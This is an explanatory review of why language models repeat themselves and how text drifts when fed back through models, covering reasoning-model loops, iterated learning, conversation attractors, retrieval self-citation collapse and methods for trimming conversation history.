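Researchers also disagree about whether the tendency comes from the training data or from the network. The strongest evidence for the data is an experiment by Li and colleagues (2023), who trained GPT-2 on text sorted by how repetitive it was and found that more repetitive text produced more repetitive models. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (Vera Zúñiga, 2026) compares 17 models and suggests that data is not the whole explanation. Each model repeatedly predicted the next token from only the last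 two. Pythia and GPT-Neo models were trained on the same corpus, but Pythia models often ended up writing line breaks forever, while two of the three GPT-Neo models mostly reached the line break and then went on to other tokens. The test is far from normal use, and Vera Zúñiga acknowledges that an observational comparison cannot refute an experiment that changed the data.

### Loops in reasoning models

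Pipis and colleagues tested nine open reasoning models on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition for schools. They collected 20 responses to each problem at each of six temperatures between 0 and 1. Every model looped at low temperature, and looping decreased as the temperature rose.

Within each family, smaller models looped more. Two Qwen models were trained on reasoning from the same larger model, DeepSeek-R1. At temperature 0 (greedy decoding), the one with 1.5 billion parameters looped in 76% of its responses and the one with 32 billion in 37%. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its responses, while its teacher, QwQ-32B, whose text it was trained on, looped in 4%. A student that had learned its teacher's distribution perfectly would loop as rarely as the teacher, so Pipis's team conclude that errors in learning are a key cause.

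Models looped more on hard problems. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51% of its responses to the 20 problems that were hardest for it, compared with 13% for the 20 easiest. Microsoft's Phi-4 reasoning models were the exception. They often reached the answer and then endlessly repeated that they would present it in plain text, and they did this more on problems they could solve.

The ordinary instruction-tuned versions of Qwen and Phi-4 mostly looped very little. Pipis's team attributes the reasoning models' greater looping to their training text, which contains many restatements, double checks and fresh starts.

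*Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, reports no significant correlation between looping and either model size or distillation. It tested models on LoopBench, a new set of 700 problems in long arithmetic and logic puzzles. But looping in the distilled Qwen family fell from 62% at 7 billion parameters to 50% at 32 billion, while three Qwen3 models of 8 to 32 billion all stayed near 30%. Size therefore seems to reduce looping in some families but not to predict it reliably across them.

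In Duan's tests, every type of model, including base models, got stuck repeating digits, but mainly reasoning models got stuck repeating whole statements. Two closed models from 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, looped on about 5% of the problems with thinking switched on, nearly always repeating digits.

### When the useful step is hard to learn

Pipis and colleagues built a small artificial task to show how an error in learning can become a loop. The task uses a star graph, in which several separate paths lead outwards from a central node, the root. The model receives a shuffled list of the connections, a start node next to the root, and a goal at the end of one path. It must write a walk from the start to the goal. The only difficult choice is at the root, where the model must work out which path leads to the goal before taking the first step along it.

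The training walks imitate reasoning that sometimes starts over. At every node, a walk moves towards the goal with probability 0.7 and jumps back to the start with probability 0.3. A move forward represents the next step of a proof, and a jump back represents restating the problem.

Their Proposition 3.1 describes what happens if a model cannot tell which forward step is right. Imagine n equally common situations, each with its own correct action. The training data takes that action with probability 1 − p, and an easy action, the same in every situation, with probability p. A learner that cannot distinguish the situations has to use one set of probabilities for all of them. Training then minimises

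$$-p\,\log q_0 \;-\; \frac{1-p}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log q_i$$

where $q_0$ is the learner's probability for the easy action and $q_1, \dots, q_n$ are its probabilities for the others. Since the probabilities must add up to 1, the minimum is at $q_0 = p$ and $q_i = (1-p)/n$. In other words, the learner matches how often each action occurs on average.

With p = 0.3, the easy action, jumping back, has a probability of 0.3 whatever n is. If the model can identify the useful action with certainty, that action has a probability of 0.7. If the model confuses it with one other, each gets 0.35, and greedy decoding still moves forward. With three candidates, each gets only 0.23, so greedy decoding jumps back instead. The walk soon returns to the root, where the same choice sends it back again. Pipis's team call this risk aversion. The training walks moved forward more than twice as often as they jumped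 back, yet the model never moves forward from the root.

Unlike this idealised learner, a real network can read the whole walk so far. Pipis's team trained one with 85 million parameters on graphs with five paths, and it still moved back and forth between the start and the root. Under greedy decoding it reached the goal in 5.48% of cases, compared with 20% for choosing a path at random. With shorter paths, it learned the right choice and the loops disappeared. A network too small to learn that easier task also looped; a one-layer version returned from the root to the start about 53 times per walk.

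Something similar happened when OpenThinker3-1.5B tried to solve an AIME problem about sorting pairs of letters into words. It kept restating that each word has its letters in alphabetical order. The researchers cut the text where the final loop began and had the student and the teacher each continue it 50 times at temperature 0.7. GPT-5, acting as judge, found a useful insight in 1 of the student's continuations and 34 of the teacher's.

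### Small errors that persist

Loops can also arise when no step is hard to learn. In another version of the task, each training walk took one of the five paths at random and started again from the root after reaching a wrong end. A perfect learner would give each path a probability of 0.2. The trained network's probabilities were off by only about 0.05, but they tended to favour the same path at each return to the root. The most probable path was the same on 80% of consecutive visits, compared with 20% if it had changed at random. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable option, so even this slight preference made the network repeat the same path. It took its most frequent path nearly 12 times per walk on average and reached the goal in only 44% of cases.

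Self-conditioning, in which taking a path makes the model more likely to take it again, doesn't fully explain the preference. The second-ranked path also stayed the same on 60% of consecutive visits, even though greedy decoding never takes it.

OpenThinker3-1.5B showed this pattern on a problem about eight-digit numbers divisible by 22. It made a mistake, reached a contradiction and started again, then repeated the same mistake five more times.

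Growing confidence makes either kind of loop harder to escape. In the real examples, the probability of the top token rose towards 1 as the loop went on. Pipis's team reproduced this in the task with the hard choice by making one in a thousand training walks go back and forth endlessly between start and root. The probability of jumping back then climbed towards 1 during a loop, whereas it had stayed near 0.3 without those walks. At temperature 0.2, the average number of returns to the start rose from about 6 to 34. A few repetitive pages in a training corpus might therefore be enough to produce self-reinforcement.

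A model can also get stuck in a loop that another model wrote. QwQ-32B found the mistake and solved the problem in all five greedy attempts when it continued the student's text from the point where the student first reached its contradiction about the eight-digit numbers. It got stuck in the student's loop in all five attempts when it continued from a later point, after many repetitions.

### What temperature can and cannot fix

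Many developers advise users to run reasoning models at a fairly high temperature to avoid loops. In the star graph, at a root with five paths that the model cannot tell apart, jumping back has a probability of 0.3 and each path 0.14 at temperature 1. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the probability of jumping back to 0.48, and at 0.2 it is 0.90. Raising the temperature lets the model leave the root more often, but it doesn't help the model choose the correct path. The five paths remain equally likely at every temperature, so the correct one can never have a probability above one in six.

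Walks sampled at a higher temperature can be much longer than necessary. In a version where the training walks also explored wrong paths, the model at temperature 1 needed 67.4 steps on average, compared with 24.6 for a perfect learner. It reached the goal within the length limit 72% of the time, while a perfect learner nearly always did. Where the errors were small but persistent, raising the temperature was an adequate fix. Accuracy rose to about 99%, and the walks were as short as a perfect learner's. The OpenThinker3 students resemble the first, harder case, since at high temperature they rarely looped but still wrote much longer answers than their teacher.

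High temperature also makes strange tokens more likely. Holtzman and colleagues therefore proposed nucleus sampling, which draws only from the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen threshold. In the earlier four-word example, a threshold of 0.9 would exclude only "that", the least likely word. With a threshold of 0.95, GPT-2 got stuck repeating itself in 0.36% of passages, close to the human rate. Sampling works less well for exact calculation, where an unlikely digit is usually wrong. Duan and colleagues found that loops of digits persisted even at temperature 1.

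### Penalties and changes in training

A repetition penalty lowers the scores of tokens that the model has already written, and a stricter version prevents it from repeating any sequence of a given length. Welleck and colleagues note that this also removes repetitions that people would naturally use. For example, a ban on repeated four-word sequences would prevent a history of Tarnwick from naming "the Tarnwick Bridge Company" twice. Like temperature, penalties could stop a model from jumping back to the start but would not help it choose which path to take.

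Training can reduce self-reinforcement directly. In Xu and colleagues' method, DITTO, the model reads a sentence repeated many times and learns to give each copy half the probability of the previous one. Under greedy decoding on Wikipedia text, the share of duplicate sentences fell from 14.5% to 2.85%, and the model's perplexity on human text improved slightly. The strongest form of unlikelihood training reduced the share to 0.05%, but the model's continuations usually had little to do with the opening. With DITTO, 22% of the four-word sequences in the output were still repeated, compared with 1.1% in human writing.

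Pipis and colleagues prefer to change training so that the model learns what it otherwise misses. When they changed the training walks to favour paths not yet tried, the network with small persistent errors stopped looping and reached the goal every time under greedy decoding. For real models, they suggest adding short hints to a teacher's text wherever the student predicts it badly, but they have not tested this. Reinforcement learning does not necessarily reduce looping. Phi-4-reasoning looped in 43% of its responses, and a version with a little additional reinforcement learning looped in 45%.

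It may also be possible to catch a loop before it starts. Duan and colleagues found that reasoning models begin to repeat ideas before they repeat wording, often in a burst of sentences that open with "But" or "Wait". They built a monitor that checks for the shift in the network's internal activity that accompanies this change, so that a program could predict a loop of statements early.

### Repetition in diffusion models

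Models that don't write one token after another can also repeat themselves. Continuous diffusion language models start from random numbers and refine a numerical representation of the whole text in many steps, choosing the tokens only at the end. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied a family of these models called ELF in *A Dominant Self-Conditioning Direction Drives Repetition in Unconditional Continuous Diffusion Language Models*. Of the texts from ELF-B, 90% had a higher share of repeated four-word sequences than 95% of a set of news articles did.

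They attribute the repetition to self-conditioning, a design feature that feeds each step's estimate of the finished text into the next step. (Sinha uses the same term differently, for the effect of a model's past errors.) Strengthening the feedback between steps increased repetition, and a model trained without it produced almost none. As in an ordinary loop, output returns as input, but here it returns before there are any tokens to copy.

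Penalties on repeated tokens would therefore act too late. The researchers instead compared the feedback in the most and least repetitive quarters of 4,096 generated texts and subtracted the average difference at every step. This reduced the share of repeated four-word sequences in ELF-B's output from 7.28% to 4.48%, with almost no change in grammar scores. However, 74% of the texts were still more repetitive than nearly all the news articles.

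Perplexity became worse after this correction because the model that computed it gave higher probabilities to repetitive text. Holtzman's greedy passages had shown the same bias. A developer who selects the model whose output has the lowest perplexity could therefore choose the one that repeats itself most.

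## What happens when text passes through a model again and again

A repetition loop arises within one text, which the model can still read from the beginning. Text can also pass through a series of separate calls, each taking the previous call's output as its input. This happens when a user asks for a rewrite of a rewrite, or when one agent works from another agent's summary. The text can change a great deal over the series even though the weights stay fixed.

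Suppose a model rewrites the history of Tarnwick 50 times, and each call sees only the latest version. If version 20 leaves out the flood, version 21 can include it only if the model invents it or learned about it in training. This process is a Markov chain, meaning that the next state depends only on the current one. The state is the latest text, and each text has some probability of leading to any other.

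A probability distribution over texts is stationary if another step of the chain leaves it unchanged. The chain approaches the same stationary distribution from every starting text if it can eventually get from any text to any other and has no fixed cycle, such as alternating between two versions. Some chains instead have sinks, texts or groups of texts that the chain can enter but never leave. If a chain has several sinks, the starting text and chance determine which one it ends in. Researchers use the looser term "attractor" for a text, or a property of texts, that chains move towards from many starting points.

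### Iterated learning

In *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, Griffiths and Kalish (2007) worked out where such a chain ends if every learner in it is ideal. Each learner hears some utterances, infers which language produced them, and produces utterances for the next learner. Learners start with a prior, P(h), the probability they give each hypothesis h about the language before hearing anything. They use Bayes' rule to combine the prior with the utterances they hear, d, and get the posterior, P(h|d).

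If each learner picks a hypothesis at random according to the posterior, the chain converges to the prior, whatever the first learner heard. To see why, suppose that the learners' hypotheses already follow the prior. The data they produce then have the overall probability P(d), and the next learner picks hypothesis h with probability

$$\sum_d P(h\mid d)\,P(d) \;=\; \sum_d P(d\mid h)\,P(h) \;=\; P(h)$$

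The prior is therefore a stationary distribution of the chain, and the chain converges to it from any starting point if it has no states it can't leave and no cycles of fixed length. The chain uses the first data only once but applies the prior at every step.

In a small example with numbers from the paper, dialects A and B have the same words for half of all objects and different words for the rest. Speakers use the wrong word 5% of the time. Each learner starts with a prior of 0.6 for A and hears one object named. If the dialects agree on that object, the learner gets no evidence and the probability of A stays at 0.6. A word typical of A raises it to 0.97, and a word typical of B lowers it to 0.07.

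The first speaker's dialect soon makes almost no difference to which dialect later learners adopt. If the first speaker uses dialect B, the probability that a learner adopts dialect A is 0.36 for the first learner, 0.50 for the second, 0.56 for the third and 0.59 for the fifth. If the first speaker uses A, the probability falls from 0.76 for the first learner to 0.60 for the fifth.

Learners who always pick the likeliest hypothesis, by contrast, choose A whenever they have no evidence. A learner who hears a B speaker therefore adopts A with probability 0.525, while a learner who hears an A speaker adopts B with probability only 0.025. In the long run 95% of learners speak A, although its prior probability is only 0.6. Even a slight preference for A, such as a prior of 0.51, would give the same 95%, because these learners use the prior only to break ties.

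The result also requires that learners sometimes change dialect. If A and B shared no words and speakers never made mistakes, everyone would speak the first speaker's dialect. Kalish (2007) reports in *Iterated Learning* that chains of people learning mathematical functions from one another did converge to their own biases.

### How far the theorem applies to language models

A model's weights resemble a prior in that they stay fixed and affect every call, but the comparison is otherwise loose. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, avoid assuming that language models have priors in the way people do. Also, a model told to rephrase a text has the task of preserving it, not inferring what produced it. If the model preserved every text perfectly, every text would be a sink.

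The theorem assumes that all learners share one prior and learn in the same way, which is no longer true when different models take part. The outcome also depends on decoding. Greedy decoding always gives the same output for the same input, so there is no randomness to weaken the influence of the starting text, and the chain may end up alternating between a few texts. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) describe experiments by Wang and colleagues in which repeated paraphrasing ended up alternating between two versions.

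### Rewriting as a telephone game

Perez's team took 20 texts written by people, including scientific abstracts, and passed each through a chain of 50 calls to the same model. Each chain used one of three instructions: rephrase the text without changing its meaning, take inspiration from it to write a new one, or continue it. The team ran five chains for each combination of text, instruction and model, using six models that included GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and Llama3-70B. They measured the toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length of every version.

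To locate attractors, they fitted a straight line that predicts a property at step 50 from its value in the original text:

$$\text{final value} = I + s \times \text{initial value}$$

If the slope s is between −1 and 1, repeating the whole chain leads towards an attractor at I/(1 − s), whose strength is 1 − s. For example, if I is 300 characters and s is 0.4, the attractor is at 500 characters and its strength is 0.6. A text of 1,500 characters would shrink to 900 after one 50-step chain and to 660 after a second.

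Every combination of model, instruction and property had an attractor in this sense. This definition is easy to meet, since any tendency for long texts to shrink and short ones to grow would satisfy it. The strength of the attraction is more informative. It was strongest when models continued a text, weaker when they took inspiration from it, and weakest when they rephrased it. The two-dialect example follows the same pattern. If the dialects shared more words, each utterance would be weaker evidence of the speaker's dialect, and the influence of the chain's starting point would fade sooner.

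Toxicity had the strongest attractors and quickly fell to almost zero. Chains of GPT-3.5 and Llama3-8B made texts shorter on average, while chains of GPT-4o-mini and Mixtral made them longer. Rephrasing largely preserved how positive the texts were.

A model's first output was a poor guide to its output at the end of a chain. In one comparison, Mistral-7B wrote less toxic text than Llama3-8B at the first step, but by the ninth step Llama3-8B's text was much less toxic. Developers who choose a model by testing single replies could miss such a reversal. The experiment does not show how well facts are preserved, because none of its four measurements tracked whether details such as the Tarnwick bridge's 1849 opening date stayed the same.

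### Texts that keep their shape

Some texts withstand repeated passes through a model better than others. In *Anchored or Drifting*, Łapacz and Pawlak (2026) compared texts that a model had seen in training with similar texts that it had not. At each step, the model read a passage of fixed length and wrote a continuation. The program then added the new tokens to the end of the passage and dropped the same number from the start. With a passage of 100 tokens and 20 new tokens per step, none of the original text would remain after five steps.

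Both kinds of text moved away from the original, but those from the training data moved more slowly. Łapacz and Pawlak call the slower texts anchored and the others drifting. They suggest that an unfamiliar text moves towards whatever the model tends to write, while the process can return to a memorised one, which would make memorised texts weak sinks.

Measurements from repeated generation can improve membership inference, which tries to tell whether a given text was in a model's training data. A standard test, based on how well the model predicts the text, identified 13.2% of Pythia-6.9B's training texts while wrongly flagging 1% of other texts. Adding the measurements raised the share identified to 23.9%. More than half of the gain came from one collection of mathematics questions, where the rate rose from 30.8% to 75.9%. On Hacker News posts, it rose only from 2.4% to 5.2%. The anchoring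 effect of training is therefore real, but for most kinds of text it is too weak to show that a particular passage was in the training data.

Image models show the effect most clearly. In one study, researchers hid 60% of an image, had a model regenerate it repeatedly, and then ranked the original and ten other images of the same class by their similarity to the result. The original came first in 31% of cases if it was a training image and in 7% if it was not, compared with the 9% expected from guessing. For text, this suggests that a famous speech would survive repeated regeneration better than the history of an obscure town, though the study didn't test fame.

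### Two copies in conversation

When two copies of a model talk to each other, each copy normally receives the whole conversation as input. The state of the Markov chain is then the full transcript, which grows with every turn, so no state repeats. An attractor in this setting is a topic or style that many conversations settle into.

The best-known example is the "spiritual bliss" attractor state in conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic described in the system card, or safety report, it published with the model in May 2025. In Asterisk's *Claude Finds God*, the researcher who set up the experiments recalls that nearly all the conversations turned to consciousness and philosophy, then to "spirals of gratitude", and finally to something like bliss. Ko and Geiping put the share at more than 90% and say the conversations ended in symbols and a very small vocabulary.

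The pattern also appeared in automated tests where models had specific tasks or roles, some of them harmful. According to a passage of the card quoted in *Why Are These AI Chatbots Blissing Out?*, the models reached the same state within 50 turns in about 13% of these interactions. The card says the behaviour emerged without intentional training for it.

Nobody has established the cause. The blogger Scott Alexander proposed that each copy replies a little more warmly than its partner did, so a small bias compounds. If he is right, iterated learning is a poor model of these conversations, because a chain of sampling learners approaches its prior and doesn't go beyond it.

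Later models settle on other subjects. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a summary of tests that Anthropic ran for its 2026 model Claude Mythos Preview, covers 200 conversations of 30 turns for each of seven Claude models. Consciousness was still the most common main topic for Claude Sonnet 4 (about 72% of conversations) and Opus 4 (about 35%). Opus 4.6 talked most about performativity (46%), and half of Haiku 4.5's conversations were mainly about the conversation itself. The attractor therefore seems to depend on how a particular model was trained, and bliss is not a general endpoint for language models. The 35% for Opus 4 is the share of conversations mainly about consciousness, while the earlier 90% is the share that went through the whole progression towards bliss, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

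Ko and Geiping studied the same question in other companies' models. They staged 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics, either between two copies of one model or between different models. They converted each message into a list of 384 numbers representing its meaning and style, and compared where the debates ended.

When copies of the same model debated each other, the debates started out alike across models and then moved apart, with each model tending towards its own region. Ko and Geiping support this with a score that divides the average squared distance to the nearest other model's endpoints by the model's own spread, and they treat any value above 1 as a sign of separation. But those distances already include the spread of both models, so two models with identically distributed endpoints would score 2, and four of the eight models scored less than that. The style of the messages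 and the fact that repeated runs returned to similar regions are better evidence. On a scale from 0 to 1 for comments about the conversation itself, Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 0.33 and the next-highest model averaged 0.12.

Some models moved further toward their partners than others. The researchers scored how far a partner pulled each model. A score of 0 means the model ended where it does when talking to its own copy, and 1 means it moved all the way to its partner's usual endpoint. GPT-4.1 nano averaged 0.67 and Claude Haiku 0.27. Haiku's partners also began to comment more on the conversation, so a verbal habit can pass from one model to another through the context alone. On average, the two models ended about 24% closer together than when they talked to their own copies. Much of the movement was toward neither model's usual endpoint, so a mixed debate is not simply a blend of the two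 styles.

The debates are also evidence that small biases don't always compound. When two copies of a model discussed a topic without assigned sides, their opinions settled at a level typical of that model instead of growing steadily more extreme.

### Retrieving its own articles

A model's text can also return to the model through the web. Many assistants use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search program finds relevant pages and puts them into the model's context. In *RAG Collapse*, Druck and Smith (2026) simulated what happens when some of those pages contain the model's own earlier answers.

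Researchers collected 1,019 questions, mostly like "What are the best restaurants in San Francisco?", and the pages that ChatGPT or Google's AI Overviews had cited for them. In each round, a model answered each question ten times using its references. The model then expanded one or more of the answers into web articles, with instructions not to change their content, and these articles were added to the references for the next round.

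The simulations differed in how quickly this happened. In one, the new articles replaced all the references after every round. In another, they replaced one reference per round. In the most realistic version, the program added one article per round to a growing pool, searched the pool and gave the model the ten most relevant passages. Druck and Smith counted a question about named things as collapsed when all ten answers listed the same ones. They counted any other question as collapsed when the two answers in every pair they sampled were paraphrases of each other.

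Of 1,528 simulations, 1,216 (79.6%) ended in collapse. In a control without the model's own articles, no collapse occurred.

| Design | Model | Questions | Collapsed at start | Collapsed at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace all | GPT-5.2 Chat | 101 | 3% | 88% |
| Replace one | GPT-5.2 Chat | 101 | 3% | 88% |
| Replace one | Gemini 3 Pro | 60 | 3% | 80% |
| Replace one | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60 | 2% | 92% |
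| Search | GPT-5.2 Chat | 101 | 2% | 77% |
| Search | GPT-5.2 | 742 | 7% | 74% |

*Results for questions about named things, from Druck and Smith.*

In one example, the question was who the best streamers are on the video site Twitch. At first, some names appeared in all ten answers and others in only two. After five rounds, every name appeared in all of the answers or in none. One streamer who had appeared in half the answers was now in every one, and another who had appeared often was gone. Nine separate runs ended with different sets of names, which would not happen if the chain converged to a single prior. The process looks more like one with many stable end states, where chance differences in the early rounds determine which one it reaches.

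Replacing just one reference with a model-written article caused 23% of the questions about named things to collapse, compared with 29% when all the references were replaced. This seems to happen because models cite their own articles more often than other pages. GPT-5.2 Chat cited its own articles 38.9% of the time, other machine-written pages 9.4% of the time and human-written pages 7.4% of the time.

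The model's own articles were cited more partly because they answered the question more directly. But even among references with top marks for directness, organisation and relevance, the model cited its own at a rate of 38.2% and the rest at 13.3%. Druck and Smith cannot tell whether this is due to the articles' style or to content that matches what the model would have said anyway. Another possibility is that its articles summarise the other references and so cover more of what the next answer needs.

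The simulated web is harsher than the real one in that only the model publishes anything new on it. The results show that the feedback is strong enough to cause collapse under these conditions, but not whether collapse is happening now. ChatGPT does already cite some machine-written pages. A detection program classified 38.9% of the pages it cited for these questions in January 2026 as at least partly machine-written, and 42.7% in June. It is unknown how many of them came from ChatGPT itself.

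Druck and Smith propose several remedies but have tested none of them. A search program could leave out machine-written pages, though a few that slipped through might still cause trouble. Such a filter would also miss an article that a person wrote from a chatbot's list. Search programs could remove near-duplicates, but this helps only if different answers exist online, and it may create false variety where people agree. Developers could also instruct or train models to give varied answers, or to rely more on what they learned in training. Retrieving smaller passages reduced collapse in early trials, probably because a short passage rarely contains a complete answer.

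### Long generation compared with retraining

Ott's term "context collapse" is based on the idea that all this is a fast version of recursive training. The evidence for this idea is one transcript, in which an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 had to work out the profit on a renovated house. The model began by sensibly listing the costs and ended in fragments about dice, a survey and a teacher. One transcript is not enough to tell how often this happens, or whether the model's earlier text caused it.

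Ott also proves theorems about collapse, but they concern a program that repeatedly fits a simple statistical model, such as a bell curve, to samples from its previous fit. Each round estimates new parameters from a limited sample, and the estimation errors add up. When each fit uses only a fixed number of new samples, the bell curve narrows to a point. The theorems do not carry over to a model writing a long answer, although both processes feed output back as input with nothing new from outside. The model estimates no parameters as it writes, and a fresh conversation restores it completely. The DeepSeek transcript also became more disordered, unlike the narrowing bell curve.

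*Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) treats retraining as separate from a chain of calls, and as a much slower process that changes the model itself. Iterated learning arguably describes retraining better than it describes a chain of calls, since each new model learns from its predecessor's output. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) interprets recursive training as iterated learning. In its experiments, five series of models grew more alike over ten generations, and a measure of the difference between them fell from 0.042 to 0.019. The paper interprets this as convergence to a shared prior.

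## Limiting what a model sees of its own earlier output

A flaw that comes from a model's context lasts only as long as the text that carries it stays there. Developers can therefore contain it without retraining, by changing what the model reads before its next reply. Each of the several ways to do this also discards text that may be useful.

### Ways to shorten the history

Suppose that a model has written its history of Tarnwick with the wrong opening year, 1894, and the user now asks for a timeline. The chat program could send the model less than the full transcript in any of these ways:

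| Measure | What it blocks | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the model's earlier replies | The false year and everything the model inferred from it | Anything in a reply that the user refers to, such as "the second paragraph" |
| Keep only recent turns | Old mistakes, unless a recent reply repeats them | The user's early instructions as well as the early replies |
| Replace replies with summaries | Wording, code and most details | Whatever the summary leaves out |
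| Discard reasoning traces | Faulty steps and abandoned ideas | The reasons behind an answer |
| Start a new conversation | All earlier text | Everything that the user doesn't paste in again |
| Give a subtask to a separate call that returns only a result | Dead ends and intermediate output | The evidence for judging whether the result is right |

Commercial systems combine these measures. Anthropic's *Context editing*, a guide for developers who build on its Claude models, describes a function that removes old tool results, such as file contents and search results. By default it starts when the input passes 100,000 tokens, and it keeps the three most recent results. A second function removes reasoning from earlier turns. For most long conversations, however, Anthropic's *Compaction* recommends automatic summaries of the older text. *LOCA-bench* (2026) describes isolating intermediate work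 by having the model write a program that calls the tools, processes their output and returns only the final result.

Clearing tool results frees space but does little against context pollution, because the results mostly come from outside the model and the model's own remarks about them stay in the context. If an agent misread the year on a web page, clearing could remove the correct year and leave the wrong one. In September 2025 Anthropic reported that context editing improved search agents' performance by 29% on an internal test, and by 39% when the agents could also save notes to files. Those figures don't separate the benefit of removing bad text from the benefit of freeing space.

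In 2025, Anthropic's *Understanding the context window* described a system that automatically removed the reasoning from earlier turns, but some current Claude models keep all of it by default. Keeping it helps them continue a line of thought and lets the server reuse stored computations. Sinha and colleagues had suggested that thinking models resisted their own earlier errors partly because the chat format removed their old reasoning. If so, models that keep it may have less protection against those errors.

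### Wrong turns early in a conversation

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when a user reveals a task piece by piece. In one problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model must work out how long he needs to have 60. A simulated user first asks only how long Jay will take, then supplies the rate, the target and the melting in separate turns. A model that answers before it learns about the melting will get three hours. With the melting included, Jay gains only 12 snowballs an hour and needs five hours.

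The researchers tested 15 models on six kinds of task, including code, database queries and mathematics. Average performance was 90% when the models received the whole instruction at once and 65% when they received it in pieces. The drop appeared even in two-turn conversations. The models' best attempts became only slightly worse, but the gap between their best and worst attempts grew much wider.

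Laban's team found that the models wrote overlong replies, offered solutions too early, guessed at missing details and then relied too heavily on their own earlier attempts. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, attribute the problem to a gap between what users intend and what models take them to mean, rather than to unreliability in the models themselves.

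If a model's earlier replies cause the drop, deleting them should restore its accuracy. Huang and colleagues tried this with 103 of the mathematics problems, and accuracy recovered only partly, so relying on earlier attempts probably explains only part of the drop. In one problem, John cuts 80% of an 80-foot tree into 4-foot logs, makes 5 planks from each log and sells the planks for $1.20 each. When Qwen3-4B had been given only the height, it assumed a diameter of 10 inches and calculated a volume. The assumed diameter would have cancelled out later, but the volume was slightly wrong, and the error carried through the next four replies and led to a final answer of $97.80. Without its earlier replies, the model gave the correct answer, $96.

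### Shortened histories in real conversations

Few real users feed a model one problem in fragments. For their main experiment, Huang's team therefore took 350 logged conversations of 5 to 10 exchanges, on subjects that included coding, business and creative writing. GPT-5.2 and three open models (Qwen3-4B, GPT-OSS-20B and an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1) answered each user message after the first, once with the full history and once with each of four reduced histories:

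- all the user's messages, with a one-sentence summary in place of each reply
- only the latest exchange
- all the user's messages, with a placeholder in place of each reply
- nothing except the current message

GPT-5 then compared each answer with the one based on the full history. It picked a winner or declared a tie, first on quality and then on staying on topic. One of the researchers checked 80 of these judgments and agreed with 92.5% of the verdicts on quality.

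Summaries and the latest exchange both kept all four models on topic about as well as the full history did, and matched it on quality for three of the four, while using roughly an eighth of the context. The researchers counted small losses as a match, so there may still have been some loss. Placeholders matched the full history on quality for only one model, although they often did as well when the history contained the model's own replies instead of the logged ones. Deleting everything substantially harmed all four models.

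One reason so much text was dispensable is that 36.4% of users' later messages were new requests that made sense on their own. Full replies could also distract the models. With summaries, the models repeated less of what they had already said, and their median answer was about 25% shorter.

### What earlier replies carry over

To measure context pollution, Huang and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 examine 729 replies that GPT-5.2 wrote with access to the full conversation history. Haiku found pollution in 14.3% of the replies and 39.3% of the conversations. In 39 cases GPT-5.2 kept to an earlier approach despite new instructions, in 30 it reused faulty or unsuitable code, and in 27 it repeated a false claim.

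When a user wrote only "Use TSNE instead", the model adapted the earlier code it could still see, so the UMAP distance metric ended up in the t-SNE code.

A user's correction may remove only part of an error. In another conversation, GPT-5.2 invented the addresses from which a program should load parts of a charting library. The user objected and gave the correct function names. The model changed the names but kept the invented addresses from its earlier code.

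The researchers also tested whether the length of the history caused the pollution. For the 96 cases of these three kinds, they replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text or code of the same length and had GPT-5.2 answer again. The pollution disappeared in all 96. A second attempt might have avoided some of the errors by chance, but is very unlikely to have avoided them all, so the content of the replies seems to be the main cause.

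### Deciding when to omit replies

Since some messages need the earlier replies and others don't, a program could decide case by case. Huang's team trained a classifier to estimate the probability P that GPT-5 would prefer the answer based on the full history. The classifier uses the current message, the conversation so far, their lengths and the type of request. The program then subtracts a charge for length:

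$$S = P - \lambda\,\frac{l}{\bar{l}}$$

Here l is the number of tokens in the earlier replies, $\bar{l}$ is its average over all turns, and λ sets the weight given to the token count. The program keeps the replies if S reaches a chosen threshold. For example, if P is 0.5, λ is 0.1 and the threshold is 0.35, the program omits earlier replies that total twice the average length (S = 0.3) and keeps those that total half the average length (S = 0.45).

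With GPT-5.2, this method kept over 99% of the performance of always using the full history, while using 87% of the tokens. In a test across all four models, it saved 38 to 49% of the tokens, and the answers were at least as good as with the full history in 88 to 93% of turns. But the classifier predicted the judge's preferences poorly, with an F1 score of 0.61 (a perfect classifier scores 1). For DeepSeek and GPT-OSS, always omitting the model's own replies worked better than always keeping them, so the classifier wasn't useful for those models. One-sentence summaries are simpler and saved far more tokens.

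### Summaries are generated text too

The main difficulty with summaries is that a model writes them, so they can carry earlier errors forward. A summary of the Tarnwick conversation might keep the year 1894 and drop the surrounding text that could have raised doubts about it. One user in Huang's data spent several turns asking GPT-4 to fix a program that should have produced ten items but produced two, then eight, then two again. The user then asked for a summary, including the code, to paste into a new conversation. That conversation would have started from the faulty code.

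Anthropic's default instructions for summaries ask the model to list the errors it encountered and the approaches that failed. This helps only with errors the model has noticed, but users can read the summary themselves. OpenAI carries earlier work forward in an encrypted item that its documentation calls "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable", so users can't check it for errors such as a wrong date.

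Repeated summarising also risks losing information suddenly. In *Agentic Context Engineering*, Qizheng Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) examined an agent whose model rewrote its notes after every task. When the notes were 18,282 tokens long, the agent's accuracy was 66.7% on AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps. The next rewrite cut the notes to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent achieved without notes. Zhang's team call this context collapse, a term Ott also uses for the deterioration of a long output.

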